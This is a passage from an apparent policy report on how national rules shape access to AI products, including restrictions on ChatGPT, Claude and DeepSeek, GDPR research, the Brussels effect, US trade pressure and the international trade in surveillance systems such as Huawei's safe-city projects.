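The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, and an American company would have to complete the same filing as a Chinese one to offer the service to the public. OpenAI also does not list mainland China among its supported countries, and in July 2024 it began cutting off developers who were using its models from there.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than 50% owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A Beijing firm's subsidiary in Singapore thus lost access to Claude, though no Singaporean or American law required this. Anthropic cited the risk that the Chinese government could compel such firms to share data or help its military.

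The US government has focused on restricting chip exports to China and has not generally forbidden companies to sell chatbot subscriptions there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before companies had to comply. Microsoft said in 2024 that business customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

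Each barrier alone would keep the products from ordinary Chinese users, so removing one would change little. Device makers get around the barriers by using a different model in China. Samsung's 2024 Galaxy phones used AI from the Chinese company Baidu in China and from Google elsewhere. Apple has found this harder. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China, but when Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026, Chinese users had to wait for it too (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*).

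### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments outside China acted against DeepSeek within weeks of its R1 model becoming famous in January 2025. They restricted different things.

| Government | Date | Who had to stop doing what | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek had to stop processing Italians' personal data | Inadequate answers to the privacy regulator |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Public agencies and critical infrastructure could not use it | Data leaking to China |
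| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal agencies had to remove it from their devices | National security |
| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | DeepSeek stopped new downloads until late April | Breaches of privacy law |

DeepSeek told Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator disagreed and opened an investigation. In South Korea, DeepSeek admitted that it had not paid enough attention to the country's strict privacy law. The regulator there found that the app had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Downloads resumed after about ten weeks, once DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

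Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek only for their own staff. An accountant at the Australian tax office, for example, could still use it on a personal laptop but not on a work laptop. Governments have good reason to treat official devices differently, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and officials' questions may reveal secret work.

None of the four measures removed the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud service before the end of January 2025. An Italian company using Microsoft's version would not send its customers' data to DeepSeek in China. For open-weight models, the rules mostly determine who runs the model and where the data goes.

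### The restricted cybersecurity models of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, although no government had asked it to withhold the model. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to secure their systems first. The launch partners it named were American, including Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic's ownership rule already excluded Chinese companies.

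Access therefore differed by country because of Anthropic's choices, not because of different national rules. The UK had a further advantage because its AI Security Institute tests Anthropic's models. A bank in Warsaw or Jakarta without access could still benefit when a partner fixed software they both used, but it could not use the model to search its own code. Anthropic later let cybersecurity organisations apply for access to newer Mythos models, which made the choice of launch partners less important.

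### What the GDPR did to apps, investment and data

Release dates show delays, but they don't cover products that nobody built. The best evidence on those comes from research on an older law, the GDPR. Economists have studied it since it took effect, usually by comparing European companies with similar ones elsewhere.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because developers cannot predict which apps will become popular. The researchers used an economic model to estimate that consumers would get about a third less benefit from apps in the long run. That estimate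 depends on the model's assumptions and excludes any benefit from better privacy.

In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of weekly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the US, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6%. The fall might be temporary if investors were only waiting to see how regulators would apply GDPR.

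Data use also fell after the GDPR took effect. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to show that, two years later, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The paper calculates that the law raised the cost of data by about 20% on average, and by more for small firms. The law was partly meant to reduce the amount of data stored, so the 26% drop is not simply a loss.

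These studies strongly support the claim that data protection rules add costs and deter some companies. They are less useful for predicting how much AI a country will have, because app stores have millions of tiny suppliers who can leave when costs rise, while most general-purpose models come from a few large companies that can afford lawyers. The rules are more likely to deter small European firms that might have built products on those models.

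### Italy's month without ChatGPT

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023, which let economists study the effects of a ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose, so many of the programmers probably got around the block.

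*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reached a different result using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures of code quality. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The larger study makes it hard to maintain that the ban halved programmers' output. The ban lasted only four weeks and affected an early version of ChatGPT, so neither study is evidence of what a long ban on today's coding agents, which do far more of the work, would do.

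Investors seem to have expected Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to hurt some companies. Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies whose work was most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. That gap may reflect investors' fear that the regulator would go on to restrict other AI tools, as well as the effects of the ban itself.

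### AI use by firms and people across countries

Business surveys do not clearly show that firms in countries with strict rules use AI less, as they should if those rules kept AI out on a large scale. In 2025, 20.0% of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 18% at the end of 2025, and the UK statistics office's was 23% in September. The gaps are too small to rank the three, because the American and British surveys include smaller firms and ask different questions. The American figure jumped in late 2025 when the Census Bureau changed its wording to cover AI in any business function.

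The differences inside the EU are much larger. In Denmark 42.0% of businesses used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania, although both countries have the same GDPR, DMA and AI Act. National regulators enforce these laws unevenly, but that could hardly explain an eightfold difference.

The mix of industries explains part of the gap in AI use between countries. About 63% of EU firms in information and communication used AI in 2025, far more than in construction or transport. Suppose 60% of technology firms and 15% of all others use AI in two countries. If technology firms make up 4% of businesses in one and 10% in the other, the national figures will be 16.8% and 19.5%. A gap as large as the one between Denmark and Romania must therefore come mostly from other things, such as the size of firms, their staff's skills and how far they had already digitised their work. Among large EU companies, 55%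 used AI, against 17% of small ones.

Figures for individuals contradict the simple version of the claim even more clearly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates led with 64.0%, followed by Singapore with 60.9%. France had 44.0% and the United States 28.3%. The American figure rose to about 31% in the first quarter of 2026, still well below France's figure for late 2025.

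Microsoft estimates usage from data on its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices. This works badly where few people use those products. Microsoft put usage in China at about 16%, but the official Chinese count of 602 million users would be about 43% of the population. Even if the true French figure were a quarter lower than Microsoft's estimate, it would still exceed the American one.

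Income strongly influences AI use. In its September 2025 *Economic Index*, Anthropic found that Claude use per person tended to be about 0.7% higher in countries with 1% higher income per person. Language also matters. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra et al., 2025) estimated that countries whose main languages have little online text had about 20% fewer AI users than their income and internet access would predict. In South Korea, the share of working-age people using AI rose from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 31% in the second, which Microsoft attributed partly to models' better Korean.

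National totals are also too coarse to show most of the delays in this section. A Spaniard who could not use Apple Intelligence in the winter of 2024 could still open ChatGPT on the same iPhone and would count as an AI user in any survey. That person lacked the convenience of an assistant that could work across the phone's own apps. To measure the effect of this, researchers would need to compare similar iPhone owners on either side of the Swiss border, before and after a feature reached the EU.

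## Whether strict rules spread to other countries

EU law seems to have delayed some AI products in Switzerland, which has no say in making that law. The *Brussels effect* is the broader claim that EU rules become normal practice in countries whose voters never chose them. In its *de facto* form, companies apply EU standards to customers everywhere because one version of a product costs less than two. In its *de jure* form, other legislatures pass laws like the EU's.

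Companies that already follow EU rules can help turn them into law elsewhere. Bradford explains in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that they may lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on domestic rivals. But companies often change their practice without any change in local law.

Both forms differ from a law's direct reach. The AI Act binds an American company whose chatbot serves people in Spain, and *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) counts this among the Act's burdens on US firms. If the company protects only its Spanish users, the rules have not spread. The de facto effect begins when it offers the same protection in Ohio, where no law requires it.

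The GDPR is the standard example of strict rules spreading to other countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it elsewhere. Some of those websites may have been preparing for a similar Californian law, passed in 2018.

### Bradford's five conditions

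Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction must meet:

1. **Market size.** Its market is too large for companies to give up.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Its institutions can write good rules and enforce them.
3. **Strict standards.** Its politicians want strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell everywhere.
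4. **An immobile target.** The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can leave.
5. **Non-divisibility.** Companies cannot easily treat each market separately, or do not want to, for legal, technical or economic reasons or to protect a global brand.

The conditions give different answers for a chatbot, the training of a frontier model and a hiring tool.

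| Condition | Chatbot | Training a frontier model | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | Met, with about 450 million people in the EU | Met, if the developer wants to sell there | Partly met, because languages and labour laws divide the market |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly met, because the AI Office supervises some chatbots and national authorities the rest | Partly met, by a small AI Office | Weak, because it depends on national authorities, many of them late |
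| Strict standards | Light duties, such as telling users they are talking to a machine | Strict, but California and New York require similar documents | Strict, but only from December 2027 |
| Immobile target | Met, because users stay put | Met for sales, but not for data centres | Met, because the jobs are in the EU |
| Non-divisibility | Mostly not met, because software can show different notices in different countries | Met, because one training run produces the model that everyone uses | Met for testing, but not for explanations to applicants |

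Chatbots fail mainly on the last condition, though their training comes closest to meeting it. If a developer removes dangerous material from its training data to satisfy the EU, the model lacks that material in Texas too. The developer can still avoid the rules by not offering the model in the EU, as Meta did with its multimodal Llama models.

Whether the EU's rules for the hiring tool spread to other countries depends on what each duty costs. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the cost of extending EU compliance to other markets with the cost of maintaining a second version. Suppose the Lyon firm also sells its software in Ohio. It has already paid for bias tests to sell in France, and keeping a separate, untested version would cost €50,000 a year, so it sells the tested version in Ohio too. But if 20,000 rejected applicants in Ohio asked for explanations each year at €10 each, that would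 cost €200,000, so the firm would probably offer explanations only where the law requires them.

The same reasoning suggests that a duty spreads to other countries most easily if companies must meet it early in development, when a change affects everything they build afterwards. An on-screen notice is added last, so it is the easiest feature to switch off in countries that don't require it.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022

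Siegmann and Anderljung worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, before ChatGPT existed. They judged each group of duties separately.

| Duties | Would companies apply them outside the EU? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Mostly unlikely, though they could make the banned practices less acceptable | Kazakhstan's legislature copied several |
| Medical devices, machinery and other regulated products | Likely | The duties start in August 2028, and most machinery has left the Act |
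| Hiring and management of workers | Plausible, if buyers see EU compliance as a sign of quality | The duties start in December 2027 |
| Credit, education and policing | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly national | The duties start in December 2027 |
| Foundation models, now usually called general-purpose models | Likely for some | Developers publish safety documents worldwide, but the EU is only one possible cause |
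| Notices and labels | Likely for some, but probably a weak effect | In force since August 2026, after China and India had written their own labelling rules |

So nobody can yet judge the forecast on high-risk systems, its main subject. Its other predictions have held up fairly well. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that lawmakers might add duties for foundation models, which the 2021 proposal did not specifically cover. They also expected companies to confine much of their compliance with the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to Europe, because treating Europe separately could be cheap, and Apple has done roughly that.

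They were less successful in predicting who would copy the law. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government, and that California was the most likely American state. China instead built its own system, as they had warned it might, and the closest American copy came from Colorado.

They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU. That is still true at the federal level, but Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which the EU does not require. If Congress passed it, companies would have to design their release process to meet the American requirement, and by Bradford's logic American rather than EU rules would spread.

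### Are companies following the EU?

The broadest evidence comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI. Of the companies with a framework, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU.

These percentages together cover fewer than 100 companies, or about 3% of the sample. Many of these companies are probably also bound by the Act, since a large share are American technology firms, which often have European customers. Citing a law in a policy document is also much easier than changing a product. Only 12.4% of all the companies studied had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

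Frontier developers apply their safety documents to models they sell worldwide, but these documents are not strong evidence that strict rules spread, because regulators mostly adopted what companies were already doing. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such documents. The EU's Code of Practice came out more than a year later. Meta also has a framework, although it refused to sign the Code. The Code probably makes the documents more detailed and harder to abandon, but California's law now has a similar effect.

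American companies have also resisted EU rules by challenging them in court, changing only their European services or making separate European versions, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* The article still argues that it is too early to dismiss the Brussels effect. The two trends can coexist, because a developer can run one safety process for its model everywhere and still offer Europeans a different app.

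### Are legislatures copying the EU?

EU laws are easy to copy. Bradford points out that they are detailed and exist in many languages, which helps countries with small ministries. Kazakhstan's bans and Vietnam's conformity assessments look like examples of such copying.

Few countries have followed the EU's approach to AI law, however. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, highlights Peru, which has two AI laws resembling the EU's and 17 further bills, but reports doubts about whether Peru can enforce them. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. In August 2025, Bradford (2025) listed Australia, Brazil, Canada and India as countries working on AI laws, and urged Europe to take the lead while the United States retreated. Within four months, India had decided it did not need an AI law and Australia had dropped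 its plan for mandatory guardrails.

In the United States, Colorado passed an AI law that borrowed the EU's high-risk category, but replaced the law before it applied. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. South Korea and Japan are harder to classify. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* notes that commentators sometimes describe the two countries' laws as EU-influenced, although both laws avoid the Act's stricter requirements. The paper leaves the question open.

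The GDPR spread further than the AI Act partly because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a country whose protection the Commission finds adequate. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* reports that governments were keen to meet the standard for that reason. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. A Peruvian firm selling hiring software in Madrid must meet all the EU rules that apply to it, even if Peru copies the Act. Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, argues that countries feel compelled to adopt EU-style rules to reach EU customers. That criticism fits the GDPR much better than the AI Act.

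Even a faithful copy of a foreign law may change little. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries adopted rules modelled on the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which had led to little litigation in the EU itself.

### American trade pressure

The Trump administration has aimed most of its trade threats at EU digital laws other than the AI Act. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The following month, American lawmakers asked for an investigation of the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

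On 23 July the EU fined Google €890 million for using its search engine and app store to steer people towards its own services. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The investigation relies on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president tax imports from countries whose trade practices are unreasonable or discriminatory. In October the administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted in Penfrat (2026).

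Bradford argued in 2014 that foreign governments could do little to stop the EU from setting global rules. So far the EU has mostly held its position on the laws Trump attacks. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* points out that the Commission's simplification package of November 2025 did not change the DMA or the Digital Services Act. A year later, EU leaders were open to a fight over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026).

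Trade pressure seems to work better on smaller economies. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a trade deal that November, South Korea promised that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* finds that Britain, Japan and South Korea have all narrowed rules that had resembled the DMA. American tariffs may therefore discourage other countries from copying EU law more than they change EU law itself.

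### Do countries compete by loosening their rules?

The opposite theory is a *race to the bottom*, in which countries relax their rules to attract AI companies and each relaxation pushes others to follow. *On the Eighth Day of Data… AI Regulation*, a law-firm outlook on JD Supra, expected such a race in 2026. In March 2026 the White House presented light regulation as a way of "ensuring American AI dominance", according to the University of Turku series.

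The EU's delay of its high-risk rules seems to fit, but people disagree about the reason. Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, blames American pressure and Chinese competition. eTrade for all blames a failure to prepare, which is consistent with the technical standards being late. But late standards don't explain why the Commission also proposed easing the GDPR for AI training. Lawfare reports that some observers consider this a partial retreat from the EU's role as a global standard-setter, though the Commission calls its package "simplification, not deregulation".

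Loosening rules may not bring much investment. Fattahi puts AI investment in 2024 at €19 billion in the EU and $109 billion in the United States, and doubts that delaying rules will close the gap, because Europe also loses skilled workers to other countries. Bradford cites research finding that businesses did not move in large numbers to countries with weak pollution rules. In AI, California passed one of the strictest American laws on frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco.

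Whether strict rules spread depends largely on whether they apply to products sold in a country or to work done there. The AI Act's duties for hiring software apply to anyone who sells it in France, so a Lyon firm selling there would not escape them by moving to Texas. If France relaxed those duties, it might get more products sooner, but it would give vendors no reason to open offices there. By contrast, rules on copyright, electricity or planning permission apply where a company trains its models. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to let developers train on protected works largely without permission, and Singapore did something similar in 2021. So countries may well compete by loosening their rules on development while strict rules on products still spread.

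### Evidence that would tell the two apart

The cleanest test is to compare the same product in places with different laws, before and after an EU duty starts. For example, researchers could apply for jobs through the same hiring software in Lyon and Ohio shortly before and after 2 December 2027. If applicants in Ohio began to get explanations at the same time as those in Lyon, companies would be spreading the rule. If vendors turned on explanations only in Europe, the de facto effect would have failed for that duty.

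Similar wording in two laws is limited evidence that one copied the other, because both may be based on the same source. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so a legislature that uses similar words may never have consulted the Act. Features specific to the EU, such as its list of high-risk uses, are better evidence of copying. Siegmann and Anderljung also warn that two governments may adopt similar rules because they are responding to the same problem.

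To test for a race to the bottom, researchers would need to check whether investment moves when rules change. The EU's delay offers a chance to compare it with Norway and Britain, which have similar economies. But electricity prices and government subsidies also affect where companies build data centres, and they change too often for a simple comparison.

### Treaties and technical standards

Governments can also agree on rules directly. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, whose human rights court ruled on Russia's face recognition, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention requires countries that join to make sure AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed it that September, and Japan and Canada signed in 2025.

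The convention is much looser than the AI Act. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country can choose how to deal with other companies. Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence. A conference of its members reviews how they carry it out but cannot fine anyone. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe states. Its looseness probably made it easier for countries with very different laws to sign. Such agreements may matter in the long run. Some scholars credit the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, more than EU law, with spreading European privacy principles.

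Technical standards could also spread EU requirements to other countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards that companies use worldwide, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to influence its work on AI, as it had with product safety. A buyer in a country with no AI law can still write a standard into a contract. But China and the United States have become more active in ISO's committees, so standards can also bring their influence to the EU. ISO's main AI management standard came out in December 2023, before the AI Act was final, and the European standards bodies still wrote a separate one on quality management to fit the Act.

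The EU is still seeking wider agreement on the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation of this kind, and most leading developers are American.

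## International trade in surveillance systems

Police forces in countries without an AI industry can still scan crowds by buying the equipment abroad. Many buy it through a *safe city* contract, in which a supplier provides street cameras and tools to search the footage. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's Safe Cities* counted 73 such agreements with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 52 countries, using public sources up to September 2019. The count includes memoranda of understanding, so some of the 73 may never have led to a working system.

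### What a safe city contract contains

A full contract can have five parts, which often come from different companies:

- **Cameras and cables.** Some cameras read number plates or capture faces clearly enough to match them.
- **Matching software.** In January 2018 Huawei tested a system in which it supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform and another Chinese company, Megvii, supplied the face recognition, according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*.
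- **A command centre.** The Chinese package often includes a control room from which police can follow people through public space in real time, as Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks* describes.
- **Financing.** A loan from the Export-Import Bank of China paid for Mauritius's $455 million project, according to Shinn (2023).
- **Training and maintenance.** Officers have to learn the software, and somebody has to repair the cameras for years afterwards.

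Cameras can be a small part of the price of a surveillance system. Dividing the whole contract price by the number of cameras gives about $22,000 per camera in Uganda, about $114,000 in Mauritius and about $220,000 in the first phase of Ghana's project, but the contracts covered different things. The Mauritian police signed for 20 years and also leased a radio network, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l’Audit- Safe City* (2021), which reported that the state auditors found the contracts opaque.

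It can be hard to tell which company supplied which part of a surveillance system. In Myanmar, local firms won the tender for one city's system. Huawei told Human Rights Watch that it supplied only standard equipment and that the recognition software was not its own. Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, said that its customers abroad were distributors and installers, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar expands facial recognition ready surveillance safe cities*. A rule covering only direct sales to governments would not cover either company.

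### Uganda's cameras, from purchase to use

Uganda's police said that a $126 million camera system from Huawei would sharply reduce violent crime, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019). In 2019 Parliament let the government borrow $104 million for the system from Standard Chartered, a British bank. The police installed 3,233 cameras around Kampala, the capital, and then 2,446 in other towns and along highways.

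A parliamentary committee later found that many cameras had failed and that others took very poor pictures, according to Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question*. The committee blamed the purchase specifications, and could not establish whether the government had negotiated a clause making the supplier liable for defects. Repairs would cost 187 billion shillings, nearly half the value of the loan. The committee's chair complained that when a police officer was killed near a camera, the police could not produce pictures of the killers.

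An anonymous source gave the newspaper these causes: contractors had never built some of the planned fibre links, cameras in Kampala lacked memory cards and so lost footage when the power failed, and one police region had a single technician for more than 600 km of cable. In September 2024 President Yoweri Museveni said he had learned that the cameras did not work well at night, according to The Standard's *Museveni Demands Answers Over Non-Functional CCTV Cameras, Digital Number Plate Delays* (2024).

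The government disagreed. In March 2025 a minister told Parliament that the cameras were operating normally (The Independent, *MPs grill police over malfunctional CCTV system*, 2025) and that average performance was above 80%. Both sides could be right, because a camera that sends a dark picture may still count as working. At the same meeting the police said a third phase would need another $62 million, according to New Vision's *Police need sh227.5b for national CCTV project phase III*.

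The network did help the police after protests in November 2020 over the arrest of Bobi Wine, an opposition presidential candidate. The Financial Times reported that police had used the cameras, with Huawei's facial recognition, to find some of the more than 800 people they arrested. A system can therefore be unreliable for solving murders, which requires a good picture from one particular place, and still be useful for identifying people in a crowd that passes many cameras.

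Other countries have had maintenance problems like Uganda's. In Lahore, Pakistan, about 2,500 of 7,678 cameras did not work, and almost none of the 1,000 with facial recognition did (Biometric Update's *Pakistan safe city project stalls*). In Islamabad, a Senate committee told the police to make Huawei maintain its equipment for at least ten years, according to Dawn.

### Unrest and police purchases inside China

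The best evidence on what governments do with these systems comes from a group of economists including Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) examines whether local unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. It combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of about three million procurement contracts.

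Police bought more surveillance systems in the three months after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid local growth, could cause both unrest and purchases. To address this, the researchers used the weather, which can affect whether a protest takes place but has no obvious direct effect on what software the police buy months later. They used an algorithm to find the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted unrest in a prefecture on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then measured how police purchases changed in response to the part of the unrest that the weather explained. The estimated effect rose to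 between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 divisions was 0.24, so the published figure is probably too high.

Measuring whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder, because police buy most where they expect it. The researchers therefore compared how prefectures reacted to weather that usually brings unrest. Where the police already had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had also bought many high-resolution cameras, it had about half its usual effect. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals or banks.

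This is good evidence that Chinese police buy the technology in response to unrest. The evidence that it suppresses unrest is weaker. Although the weather is random, police choose how much AI to buy, and forces that invest heavily in it may also use other methods of control. Beraja and colleagues allowed for police hiring but could not allow for everything. Their data on unrest also come from news reports, so if officials with more AI also censor more, reported unrest would fall even if actual unrest did not. They found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of event, which makes censorship a less likely explanation. They do not argue that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

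### Government data and commercial software

A police contract can also give a company useful data. Face recognition improves with pictures of the same people from many angles, which street cameras supply. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether companies turn that data into products for ordinary customers. They measured how each firm's software output changed after its first police contract, then compared the changes between firms with contracts from prefectures with many cameras per person and firms with contracts from prefectures with few. Because all these firms had won police contracts, the general benefits of having the police as a customer should largely cancel out.

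Over three years, firms in the prefectures with many cameras produced about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% over their output before the contract. They also produced 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which supports the view that the data caused the difference.

But the researchers could not see what data any firm received. They inferred it from the number of cameras in each prefecture, and prefectures with many cameras may differ in other ways. The firms that won contracts there were also older and better funded. The result held after the researchers controlled for firms' size and past output, the local economy and the value of the contract. However, it is based on the number of registered products, which does not measure their quality.

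Police contracts also seem to help firms sell abroad. *AI-tocracy* found that winning a police contract after local unrest tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting. The increase was from a low base, with only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms.

### Who buys from China and who buys from the United States

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, drawn mainly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. The table gives the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 largest economies.

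| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, partly because they are richer. But one study found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for income and distance and using China's trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, as a benchmark. Chinese aid did not explain this pattern, and American sales did not show it.

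Weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance systems from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Higher unrest did not make mature democracies more likely to buy from China, and it did not increase purchases from the United States.

The evidence is weakest on timing, because the data are yearly and don't show whether a deal came before or after a protest in the same year. Large projects also take time to arrange, so a deal announced in a year of unrest may have been under discussion long before. Mauritius's project, for example, began with an unsolicited bid from Huawei in 2015, according to L'Express, and the government first mentioned it publicly the next year. Companies may also publicise their sales selectively. The researchers point out that American firms have announced sales to Kuwait, and the results held when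 American exports were left out.

Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They don't conclude that the purchases caused the decline, since a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. The decline was similar but less certain in countries that bought from the United States. Of 21 countries that bought more than the typical amount from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought less. These numbers are suggestive but too small to support a firm conclusion.

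### Whether China exports authoritarian rule

*Dark Path* (2026), a paper on Chinese projects in El Salvador, argues that China is deliberately exporting its domestic security model through police advisers, training and surveillance equipment. A March 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found risks of digital authoritarianism in Chinese-supplied systems across 11 African countries, including Uganda, according to Biometric Update (*Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*).

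Chinese companies actively seek business abroad. Mauritius had discussed only an upgrade to its police cameras before Huawei's bid turned the plan into a much larger project. In 2017 Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras with facial recognition for free, hoping to expand across France, according to Privacy International's *Huawei in Valenciennes*.

Another explanation is that governments buy these systems because they want them, not because of a Chinese plan. The 2025 trade study supports this, since purchases rise when a government faces unrest. Uganda's financing also fits this explanation better. Biometric Update describes the 11 African projects as relying on Chinese loans, but Uganda's loan came from a British bank.

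Countries other than China and the United States also sell similar surveillance tools. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company had supplied face recognition to the Shanghai police, and that Swedish cameras had been used in Chinese surveillance networks. Hungary's spyware came from Israel's NSO Group. In the trade study, about two-thirds of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies involved neither a Chinese nor an American seller.

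People on this side of the argument often cite an index published in 2019 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) quotes its main figures. China was the largest supplier, but 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. These percentages measure how many governments had adopted the technology, not how they used it. Denmark could be listed for a traffic camera, and another country for a system that finds dissidents. The index is now mainly of historical interest. It found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries, while a 2022 update found it in 97 of 179 and the trade study found buyers in 136.

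Chinese firms sell surveillance systems disproportionately to governments likely to use them for repression, which partly supports the claim that China exports authoritarian rule. But the evidence does not show that the sales made those governments more authoritarian, and most would probably have found another supplier.

### Export controls

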